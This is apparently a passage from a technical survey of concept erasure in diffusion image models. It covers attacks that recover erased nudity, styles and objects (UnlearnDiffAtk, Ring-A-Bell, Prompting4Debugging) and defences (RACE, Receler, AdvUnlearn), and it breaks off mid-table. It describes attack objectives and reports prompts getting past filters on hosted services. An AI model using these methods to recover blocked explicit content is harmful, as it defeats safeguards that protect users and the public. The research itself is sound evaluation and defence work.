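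With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the diffusion classifier correctly identified 87.3% of pictures on a benchmark of pet breeds and 61.4% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. On ImageNet, one CLIP model reached 58.2% and a larger one 76.8%. The diffusion classifier is also slow, taking about 1,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

UnlearnDiffAtk runs the classifier in reverse. It fixes a picture that shows the erased concept and searches for words that the erased model would score highly as its label. Computing the full probability would require a list of other labels, so Zhang, Jia and colleagues replace it with a bound in which the other labels' errors no longer affect the search. The attack then only has to find words that minimise $E$ for the picture, which is the objective of textual inversion with vocabulary entries instead of a free vector.

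Restricting the search to words also weakens the objection that the search teaches the model the concept. Four tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 49,000 carry at most about 62 bits of information, far too little to describe the appearance of an unfamiliar object in detail. When a few added words make the model generate a church again, most of the information about the church's appearance must come from the model and the rest of the prompt.

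Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested 142 nudity prompts on ESD and reported an attack success rate of 76.05%, compared with 69.71% for Prompting4Debugging on the same prompts, a difference of nine prompts. Their search was also faster, taking about 26 minutes per prompt instead of 35. The success rate didn't depend much on the source of the target pictures, and was still 73.94% with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

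The object tests used 50 prompts per class. ESD's rate rose from 14% to 60% for churches, from 4% to 54% for parachutes, from 2% to 36% for tench and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. For Van Gogh's style, it rose from 2% to 32% if the classifier had to rank him first among 129 classes, and from 16% to 76% if he only had to be in the top three. Under attack, the looser rule raised the rate by 44 percentage points, more than the 30 points the attack added under the stricter rule.

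### A search that needs only a text encoder

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) introduces Ring-A-Bell, a method that searches for prompts without access to the target model. It needs a text encoder, such as CLIP's, which is public. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept to estimate a direction for that concept in the text embedding space. It then looks for words whose embedding is close to that of an ordinary prompt shifted in that direction.

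Hsu and colleagues generated one picture for each of 95 nudity prompts. ESD produced nudity for 12 of them (12.63%) with the original wording and 34 (35.79%) with the rewritten wording. The total was 53 (55.79%) when a prompt counted as a success if any of three differently configured searches worked. Comparing this last figure with the first is unfair because the attack had three attempts and the original wording had one.

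The rewritten prompts also raised the rate for unmodified Stable Diffusion, from 52.63% to 93.68%. Ring-A-Bell adds the concept to the request, so some of the increase on ESD may come from asking for more nudity rather than finding a gap in the erasure. Like Chin and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues also got prompts past filters that check typed text and finished images, including filters on some hosted services.

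| Test | What the tester needs | Nudity prompts for ESD | Success on ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting4Debugging | Weights of the erased and original models | 361, all blocked by ESD beforehand | 50.65% and 47.19%; 66.58% combined |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights of the erased model and a picture of the concept | 142 | 76.05% |
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder and pairs of sentences | 95 | 35.79%; 55.79% for three searches combined |

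These results are as dated as those of Concept Inversion, and they can't be used to rank the tests. Prompting4Debugging scored between 47% and 67% when its developers ran it and almost 70% when Zhang, Jia and colleagues did, even though both teams attacked ESD.

### Ordinary prompts that bring concepts back

Effective prompts can take much less effort to produce. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, which contains no optimised prompts. It describes 79 everyday objects from 11 categories using every combination of size, colour and material, where each attribute has one of three values or is left out. This gives 64 descriptions per object and 5,056 prompts in all, such as "an image of a small red wooden car".

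They tested six erasure methods, generating four pictures per prompt. The methods included ESD, Unified Concept Editing and AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues trained to withstand adversarial prompts. They used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to check whether the object appeared. According to CLIP, the original model drew the requested object 92.70% of the time. After erasure, the object or one of its variants still appeared in 23.08% of cases with the best method and 34.44% with the worst. With AdvUnlearn, the figure was 24.70%. The object returned more often when the description differed more from its bare name.

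Whole categories were even easier to recover. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle at least 91% of the time with every method. They write that eight of the eleven categories stayed above 80% for all six methods, but their results support only seven.

The category result is weak evidence that erasure is insecure, because the developer named only "vehicle" and it is debatable whether that covers bicycles. The red car is more troubling because the prompt contains the erased word. Erasing more broadly would not be a simple fix, since the same models' accuracy on concepts they should have kept had already fallen from 92.17% to between 53.30% and 66.85%. The models also applied attributes to the wrong object, so a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. The benchmark covers only objects and doesn't show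 how well erasing nudity or an artist's style would work.

### From a picture to a success rate

Most nudity tests begin with I2P. *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced it because an existing benchmark for toxic language contained prompts that described nothing visible. I2P covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, so testers have to choose which prompts to use for nudity. Hsu and colleagues took prompts with a nudity percentage above 50%, while Chin and colleagues took prompts that worked on the original model but failed on the erased one.

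The tester then generates pictures from the chosen prompts and passes them to a detector, usually NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester decides which parts count and sets a threshold. A picture counts as nudity if any of those parts scores above the threshold.

This first round gives the success rate without an attack. The tester then repeats it with the prompts the attack found to get the rate with an attack. Zhang, Jia and colleagues count in the ASR both the prompts that succeed before the attack and those that succeed only because of it, so interpreting the total requires both numbers. Unified Concept Editing had an ASR of 94% for Van Gogh's style under UnlearnDiffAtk, but the plain prompts already succeeded 62% of the time. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports the rate without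 an attack separately.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts with one picture each. The erased model produces nudity for 50 of them without any attack, and an attack recovers it for 20 of the other 50. Counting only the prompts that the model had blocked gives an ASR of 40% (20 out of 50). Dividing the same 20 by all 100 prompts gives 20%. The definition of Zhang, Jia and colleagues also counts the 50 prompts that produced nudity without an attack, which gives 70%.

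The number of images per prompt causes a similar problem. *EGLOCE* defines ASR as a share of prompts, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) defines it as a share of images. Chin and colleagues generated three images per prompt and counted a success if the detector flagged any of them. That rule usually gives a higher rate than counting each image separately, and never a lower one.

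### What the detector counts

Chin and colleagues set NudeNet's threshold at 0.45, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* still uses that value. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6 and reports a count of images instead of a rate. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet gives many false alarms at lower settings.

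The list of body parts varies too. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only the anus, genitals and female breasts. The second paper also uses a multimodal language model as its main judge, citing evidence that NudeNet is less reliable on synthetic images.

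The result can depend on the choice of judge. *VisualErase* (2026) proposes an erasure method and reports an ASR of 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk, as judged by NudeNet at 0.45. A stricter evaluation found no recognisable explicit anatomy in the same set. The method's developers also designed that evaluation, and they set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, which makes it more likely to miss real successes. The true rate could lie between the two. *TEA* (2026) likewise shows false alarms on pictures from FLUX, a newer model with more photorealistic skin.

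Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. A model that produces only ruined images will pass any nudity detector, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that a low rate of detected nudity doesn't show that the images still match the request.

Papers that report Ring-A-Bell results don't always run the same test. Hsu and colleagues measured 35.79% for Ring-A-Bell on ESD, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) measured 45.68%. The original experiment used 95 nudity prompts, whereas *Z-Erase* (2026) uses a Ring-A-Bell set of 285. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a shared framework meant to make such comparisons reproducible.

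Even if everyone agreed on scoring, an ASR would cover only the prompts that an attack managed to find. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability that a concept leaks through, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Across six erasure methods, their limits exceeded the measured success rates by 16.2% on average. They interpret the gap as risk that the attacks missed. The gap shows how much leakage the attacks could have missed, but some of that leakage may not exist, because an upper limit can be higher than the true rate.

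## RACE: training the image network against adversarial embeddings

A developer who can find the inputs that bring an erased concept back can also train the model on them. Pham and colleagues had suggested this after testing the first seven erasure methods, and by 2024 two research groups had developed methods based on it. Both borrowed from earlier work on image classifiers.

### Adversarial training in image classifiers

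Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. In adversarial training, the program searches for such changes while the network is still learning and trains it to give the right label anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

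Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the network's error and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner problem is the attack: find the change $\delta$ that makes the error as large as possible. The outer problem is the training: find weights $\theta$ that keep this largest error small.

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem with projected gradient descent. At each step, the program uses the gradient to move every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the error, then resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. After several steps, the network trains on the altered picture.

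Adversarial training made the network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with ordinary training was 95.2% accurate. After adversarial training, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that when they allowed large changes and trained against a weaker, one-step attack, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step one.

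A strong attack on a text-to-image model takes far longer. UnlearnDiffAtk needs about 26 minutes per prompt, and erasure can take thousands of training steps. Running one such attack at each of 3,000 steps would take 54 days for the attacks alone.

### An attack at a single denoising step

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found a search that needs much less computation and built an erasure method around it, Robust Adversarial Concept Erase (RACE). The search directly changes the text embedding of the concept's name, after the text encoder, instead of looking for words. It works at a single denoising step, whereas textual inversion averages over all of them. The idea of using one step came from the diffusion classifier, which can recognise a picture from the prediction error at just one.

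The search looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $c$ is the text embedding of the name and $\delta$ holds one change for each number in it. The condition under the $\arg\min$ means that no number may change by more than $r$. The error is the same as in textual inversion. The search lowers it, where an attack on a classifier raises it, because the aim is to produce one particular concept and not just any mistake.

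As an invented example, suppose one number in the text embedding is 0.40 and the bound $r$ is 0.05, so the search can move it between 0.35 and 0.45. If each step adds 0.02, the first two steps take it to 0.42 and 0.44. A third would take it to 0.46, so the program sets it to 0.45 instead. The text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 positions with 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in all, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

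Kim and colleagues first checked whether an attack this limited could work. They tested it on an ESD model with nudity erased, using 142 nudity prompts from I2P. To attack at step 500, for example, they denoised normally from step 1,000 down to 500, searched for $\delta$ there, and used the changed embedding for the remaining steps. They repeated this at intervals of 100 steps.

Depending on the step, the attack succeeded on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts, compared with 14% for the same prompts without an attack. Above step 500, the rate rose with the step number. Steps count down during sampling, so a higher number means an earlier attack. The changed embedding then has more of the picture left to influence, which may explain the trend. The same kind of attack also brought back Van Gogh's style and churches in other ESD models.

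### The training loop

RACE starts from a model that ESD has already erased and continues to train its denoising network. Kim and colleagues used 3,000 iterations for styles and explicit content and 2,000 for objects. In each iteration, the program

1. draws random noise and a random step $t$, and denoises as far as $t$ using the concept's name;
2. starts from a random $\delta$ within the bound and improves it with several projected gradient steps, while the weights stay fixed;
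3. updates the weights so that the perturbed embedding leads to the erased target.

The next search attacks the updated network. The attack's formula assumes a latent that comes from a picture of the concept, but the published algorithm makes its latent from noise, so it needs no pictures. A wider bound made the attack slightly more successful, but Kim and colleagues kept a narrower one because they expected the stronger attack to harm image quality.

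The loss in the third step is ESD's with a single change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RACE}}=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The perturbation appears only in the first term, which the network being trained computes. The frozen network $\theta^*$ receives the plain name, so every embedding within the bound has the same target as the name.

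RACE trains the network towards the same target for every perturbation. In the invented example from the account of ESD, that target is −0.1, because the frozen network predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept's name. If $\delta$ were also added to the embedding used to compute the target, the target would change with each perturbation. For instance, if the frozen network predicted 0.8 for a perturbed embedding, the target would become 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4.

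Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on erasing nudity. With the perturbation on both sides, 8% of the I2P prompts still produced nudity, the FID was 33.12 and the CLIP score was 0.726. With the perturbation on the trainable side only, 5% of the prompts produced nudity, the FID was 25.16 and the CLIP score was 0.745. The difference in nudity is about four prompts out of 142, so the difference in FID is the better reason to prefer the one-sided loss.

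### Robustness and image quality

Kim and colleagues tested seven concepts with Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and PEZ, a black-box attack that finds prompts using CLIP alone. Each cell gives the result for ESD first and for RACE second:

| Erased concept | No attack | PEZ | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
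| Nudity | 14% → 5% | 8% → 2% | 75% → 49% | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 27% → 11% | 13% → 8% | 84% → 75% | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 29% → 20% | 20% → 13% | 89% → 85% | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 |
| Church | 16% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 58% → 26% | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 10% | 16% → 6% | 20.64 → 25.38 |
| Parachute | 6% → 2% | 4% → 0% | 48% → 24% | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 |

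The paper's headline result is that RACE cut the attack success rate for nudity by 30 percentage points, though the table shows a cut of 33 points, from 80% to 47%. Kim and colleagues call this a "30% reduction" in the conference version, which would ordinarily mean a fall from 80% to 56%. The improvement is real, but UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered nudity for almost half of the prompts. RACE came close to full protection only for Van Gogh's style. The black-box results are less informative because PEZ rarely succeeded against ESD even without RACE.

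RACE helped least with violence and illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suspected that the words "violence" and "illegal act" describe the forbidden pictures poorly. They used CLIP to score how well each keyword matched the pictures that the original model generated from the test prompts, and got 0.658 for "nudity", 0.533 for "violence" and 0.526 for "illegal act". Three keywords are weak evidence, but the explanation fits the method, because RACE protects the area around one text embedding, and embeddings well outside that area may still produce a picture of a bloody fight.

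Kim and colleagues measured image quality by FID on 5,000 everyday captions, and it fell for every concept. FID, which is higher for worse images, rose by 1.49 for Van Gogh's style and by between 3.37 and 7.16 for the others. The rise may be smaller for Van Gogh's style because they followed ESD in editing different layers for styles than for other concepts. For nudity, the CLIP score also fell from 0.7931 to 0.7452.

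RACE also made the model worse at generating unrelated objects. After parachutes were erased, a classifier recognised other objects in 57% of the ESD model's pictures and 41% of the RACE model's. The figures were 45% and 35% for golf balls, and 57% and 53% for churches. Kim and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which is accurate only for churches. They suggest that the embeddings around a concept's name also affect neighbouring concepts.

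They then tried to adjust the balance for nudity in both directions:

| Version | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 80% | 18.88 | 0.7931 |
| RACE | 49% | 47% | 25.16 | 0.7452 |
| RACE with a penalty on weight changes | 60% | 62% | 24.42 | 0.7593 |
| RACE with related keywords also erased | 42% | 46% | 30.97 | 0.7201 |

Neither the penalty nor the extra keywords offered a good tradeoff. The penalty lost 15 of the 33 points gained against UnlearnDiffAtk and improved the FID by less than one. The extra keywords lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by one point but worsened the FID by almost six.

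### Receler's added modules

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined erasure with adversarial training some months before RACE. It leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net. Each eraser adds a correction to its layer's output. Together, the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net, and they learn from the same target as ESD.

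Training alternates between the erasers and an attack on them. In the attack phase the erasers stay fixed, and the program learns extra vectors $e$, which it attaches to the text embedding of the concept's name:

$$\min_e\;\mathbb{E}_{z_t,t}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,[c;e],t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta'$ is the model with its erasers and $\theta^*$ is the original. As in Prompting4Debugging, the search optimizes the vectors to match the original model's noise prediction. Receler then holds the vectors fixed and trains the erasers to resist them. RACE moves an existing embedding within narrow limits, whereas Receler attaches new vectors and its objective does not limit their size.

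Receler also trains its erasers to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The original model's attention maps show which regions respond to the concept's name, and training penalises any correction outside them. If the erased concept is a car, for example, the erasers should not alter the street.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using paraphrased prompts from ChatGPT, which often describe an object without naming it. With the erasers alone, a detector found the erased class in 34.9% of pictures and the other classes in 77.4%. Adding adversarial training reduced these figures to 20.9% and 76.2%. Adding the regional penalty as well reduced detection of the erased class to 17.6% and raised detection of the other classes to 82.1%, which more than made up for their small drop under adversarial training.

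Receler resisted typed attacks much better than ESD, though violence remained a problem:

| Attack | Concept | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting4Debugging | Ten object classes | 48.1% | 13.7% |
| Prompting4Debugging | Nudity | 54.3% | 31.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Nudity | 55.8% | 1.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Violence | 86.0% | 59.2% |

There was hardly any cost in quality. With nudity erased, the FID on 30,000 captions was 14.10, compared with 14.27 for the original model.

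If a model's weights are open, anyone can leave out the small eraser modules and get the unerased model back, because the original weights remain intact. RACE changes the denoising network itself, so there is no separate module to remove. Kim and colleagues also point out that Receler's adversarial training is specific to its modules, but expect their own search to work with other erasure methods.

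### The two methods in 2026

Both methods date from the early period of this research. Their developers tested them on early versions of Stable Diffusion, with attacks from 2023. Researchers still use them as baselines, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, put them side by side for nudity. MMA-Diffusion, in the third column, is another source of adversarial prompts:

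| Model | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52% | 63% | 98% | 26.32 | – |
| RACE | 23% | 29% | 21% | 25.54 | 42.73 |
| Receler | 13% | 7% | 1% | 25.93 | 40.29 |

Receler did better than RACE on every measure. The FIDs are so high partly because Sun and colleagues used only 1,000 captions, and small samples inflate FID. On I2P, RACE was barely ahead of Unified Concept Editing, which scored 24% and involves no adversarial training.

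In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) tested RACE against learned embeddings as well as typed prompts. Against typed prompts they found, as the original paper did, that RACE improves on ESD. For nudity, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 44.21% with ESD to 32.17% with RACE, and that of Ring-A-Bell fell from 36.49% to 11.42%, while the FID rose from 14.95 to 20.38. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 35.87% to 2.76%.

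RACE gave almost no protection against Concept Inversion. The learned vector brought back nudity 84.01% of the time, compared with 86.14% for ESD, and garbage trucks 92.70% of the time, compared with 93.81% for ESD. This is understandable, since RACE trains only on embeddings within a narrow range around the name, and Concept Inversion can learn a vector far outside that range. Receler uses unbounded vectors, but Saha and colleagues still describe it as broadly vulnerable across four tests that included Concept Inversion and paraphrased prompts.

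For Van Gogh's style, Concept Inversion succeeded 95.50% of the time on the RACE model, compared with 27.20% on the ESD model and 65.50% on the original Stable Diffusion. It is hard to see why RACE would make the style easier to recover than it was before any erasure. Part of the difference may come from how well each search happened to go, so this result alone is weak evidence that RACE made the model easier to attack.

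Both 2026 papers propose competing methods, so their developers benefit when the baselines perform poorly. But RACE also trails other baselines in the same comparison. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder instead of the denoising network, limited UnlearnDiffAtk to a 5.42% success rate for nudity, with an FID of 15.82.

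## AdvUnlearn: training the text encoder against adversarial embeddings

Zhang and colleagues first trained ESD's denoising network against attacks, as in RACE, and likewise got a safer model that generated worse images. Their first attempt to restore image quality undid most of the safety gain. They then developed AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder instead and leaves the denoising network unchanged.

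### The attack and the erasure

In the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers, both sides work on the same error: the attack raises it and the training lowers it. AdvUnlearn uses a looser arrangement, called bi-level optimisation, in which each side has its own loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,p_{\text{adv}})\quad\text{where}\quad p_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{p'}\;\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,p')$$

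Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p'$ for an altered version of the concept's name, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ for the altered version that works best as an attack. The formula uses the prompt $p$ rather than its text embedding $c$ because training may change the text encoder.

The inner problem is the attack. It takes the objective of Prompting4Debugging, which compares the erased model with the original:

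$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,p')=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p_c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The frozen original model $\theta^*$ receives the plain name $p_c$, and matching its predictions directs the search towards inputs that bring the concept back.

The outer problem is the erasure, and its loss has two terms:

$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,p_{\text{adv}})=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,p_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

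The first term is the squared error from ESD, now computed for the attacked prompt. The second penalises the model when its noise predictions differ from the original model's on harmless prompts $r$, which Zhang and colleagues call the retain set. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts.

Taken literally, the published formula means that the frozen model also receives the attacked prompt when computing the ESD target. For RACE, Kim and colleagues tried giving the frozen model either the attacked or the unattacked prompt, and found that using the attacked one damaged the images more. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two.

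### One iteration

Suppose a developer wants to erase nudity. In each iteration, the program

1. places a random vector in front of the token embedding of "nudity" and improves it with 30 steps of gradient descent on the attack loss, while the weights stay fixed;
2. computes the ESD error for the name with this vector attached;
3. draws five prompts from the retain set and measures how far the model's predictions for them have moved from the original model's;
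4. adds the two errors, with the second multiplied by $\gamma$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

The next iteration starts from a new random vector and attacks the updated weights. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations, with $\gamma$ set to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

The invented numbers from the account of ESD can illustrate how the two terms interact. The original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept's name, so the target was −0.1. If the original also predicts 0.5 with the adversarial vector attached and the model in training predicts 0.45, the attack has almost succeeded, and the squared error is (0.45 + 0.1)² = 0.3025. For a harmless prompt about a bicycle, the original predicts 0.30 and the model in training 0.40, which adds 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. The update will therefore mostly reduce the erasure error. Later in training,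 the model might predict −0.08 for the attacked prompt. The erasure error is then only 0.0004, which is smaller than the 0.003 for the bicycle prompt if that term hasn't changed.

AdvUnlearn's adversarial vector is a token embedding, so it passes through the text encoder with the rest of the prompt, which makes it possible to train the encoder against it. The attacks in RACE and Receler instead change the text embedding after the encoder has produced it.

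### From the denoising network to the text encoder

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity prompts from I2P, which all produced nudity in the original model. They computed the FID from 10,000 pictures, using captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives their versions in order:

| Version | Part trained | Attack during training | Retain set | ASR | FID |
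|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with plain adversarial training | Denoising network | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn, early version | Denoising network | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, final version | Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

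Plain adversarial training lowered the attack success rate against ESD by about 30 percentage points but raised the FID by 8.3. Zhang and colleagues suspected the ESD loss, which trains the model to stop drawing a concept but has no term for preserving everything else. Their remedy, a retain set, follows research on image classifiers, where extra unlabelled images had helped networks keep their ordinary accuracy under adversarial training.

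Adding the retain set recovered most of the lost image quality, lowering the FID from 26.48 to 19.88. But the attack success rate rose from 43.48% to 64.79%, undoing 21 points of the earlier 30-point reduction. At this stage, AdvUnlearn was only slightly more robust than ESD and produced slightly worse images.

Zhang and colleagues tried the text encoder next because it has fewer parameters than the denoising network, so it should train faster, and because other models can use the same encoder. Earlier research had also traced much of what determines a picture's content to a few places in the encoder, whereas the denoising network spreads this information across many layers.

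A control experiment shows why a low success rate is not enough. When ESD was applied to the text encoder without an attack or a retain set, the model generated nudity for only 3.52% of prompts, but its FID was 59.10, more than three times that of the original model. Every prompt passes through the encoder, and the ESD loss does not prevent training from distorting the embeddings of harmless prompts.

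Two other erasure methods, EraseDiff and ScissorHands, failed in the same way but more severely. Attacks on them succeeded in generating nudity only 2.11% and 7.04% of the time, but their FIDs were 233.31 and 128.53. They produced similar images regardless of the prompt.

With the attack and the retain set, the encoder version reached 21.13% at an FID of 19.34. It was much more robust than any version that trained the denoising network, and its FID was close to ESD's. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report an encoder trained with the retain set but without the attack, so it's unclear how much of the robustness comes from adversarial training and how much from training the encoder instead of the denoising network.

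Two of their other experiments suggest that the attack does matter. Training with a weaker attack made the model less robust, and so did placing the vector elsewhere. The attack success rate was 21.13% with the vector in front of the concept's name, 36.63% when the vector replaced the name, and 45.07% when it was added to the name's embedding.

UnlearnDiffAtk puts its words at the front of the prompt, where one version of AdvUnlearn places the vector during training. This probably favours that version, even though Zhang and colleagues call the attack unseen because its objective differs from the training objective. Prompting4Debugging, which shares the training objective, reached a success rate of 19.72%. The percentages are consistent with the 142 prompts of the original UnlearnDiffAtk test. If those prompts were used, the two attacks' results differ by two prompts.

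### What the retain set preserves

The retain set for nudity has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", with object names from an existing image dataset. A language model such as GPT-4 first removes any prompt that might lead to sensitive pictures, such as one that stresses attractive clothing or particular body parts. When the developer wants to erase an object, the language model removes prompts that contain the object's name or a synonym.

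The choice of prompts greatly affected the success rate. With object names from COCO, the rate was 38.03% before filtering and 21.13% after. With the same number of prompts from ImageNet, it was 51.41% before and 45.07% after. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why COCO worked better or list what the filter removed. COCO's object classes include "person", and an instruction to keep drawing people as before could work against the erasure of nudity, but this is a guess.

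These variations also reveal a cost that the FID hides. Each row changes one thing about the final version:

| Version | ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Retain weight lowered to 0.1 | 13.18% | 0.282 |
| Final version | 21.13% | 0.290 |
| Retain weight raised to 0.7 | 36.63% | 0.300 |
| Vector replaces the name | 36.63% | 0.298 |
| COCO prompts without the filter | 38.03% | 0.293 |
| Vector added to the name | 45.07% | 0.299 |
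| ImageNet prompts with the filter | 45.07% | 0.299 |
| ImageNet prompts without the filter | 51.41% | 0.301 |

The original model's CLIP score was 0.311. With few exceptions, the more robust a version is, the less closely its pictures match their prompts. Where Zhang and colleagues report an FID, it stays between 18.85 and 19.60 and doesn't rise or fall consistently with robustness, so the pictures look about equally natural across these versions.

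This weakens one of the paper's comparisons. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most closely tied to the concept, had a success rate of 11.27% for nudity, about half of AdvUnlearn's. Zhang and colleagues reply that AdvUnlearn has significantly better FID and CLIP scores. That is true of the FID, which was 33.62 for SalUn, but the CLIP scores were 0.287 for SalUn and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn, so both had fallen by about the same amount. *TEA*, which proposes another way to train only the text encoder, also found in its own tests that AdvUnlearn had the second-lowest CLIP score of eleven methods, ahead of SalUn.

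There is another reason for caution about the FID. The retain set uses COCO's object names and the FID test uses COCO's captions, so the test covers the kind of content that the training protected. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, tested the published AdvUnlearn model on harmless prompts from three sources. They generated a picture from each prompt before and after erasure, with the same starting noise, and measured the difference with LPIPS, a score that approximates how different two pictures look to a person. Lower means more similar:

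| Source of the harmless prompts | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.502 | 0.512 |
| Google's Conceptual Captions | 0.507 | 0.594 |
| Civitai, a site where people share prompts | 0.510 | 0.669 |

On COCO, AdvUnlearn changed the pictures about as much as ESD did. On the other two sources it changed them considerably more, while ESD's LPIPS score was about the same on all three. Civitai's harmless prompts may also be closer to the erased concept, because they come from a collection with many sexual prompts. Even so, this is good evidence that the retain set protects some kinds of prompt much better than others. However, LPIPS doesn't measure whether the changes made the pictures worse.

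Hu and colleagues blame the ESD loss, which Gandikota and colleagues designed for the denoising network. The loss depends only on the noise that the network predicts from the encoder's embeddings, and Hu and colleagues argue that training the encoder this way still changes the denoising process substantially for harmless prompts. Although they proposed a competing method, they confirmed that AdvUnlearn removes nudity well. On four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, it removed 88.8% to 97.2% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in the original model's pictures. On prompts from three attacks, including Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, it removed 92.5% to 99.7%.

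### A one-step attack

Most of the training time goes into the attack. On a single graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, one iteration with 30 attack steps took 78.57 seconds, so 1,000 iterations take about 21.8 hours. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version that attacks in one step. It uses the fast gradient sign method, an older technique from work on image classifiers:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,p_c+\delta_0)\right)$$

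The program starts by attaching a random vector $\delta_0$ to the front of the name (the plus sign here means attaching, not adding). It then computes the gradient of the attack loss once and moves each number in the vector by $\alpha$, down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. The step is the same size however steep the gradient is.

| Attack steps per iteration | Time per iteration | Time for 1,000 iterations | ASR | FID |
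|---|---|---|---|---|
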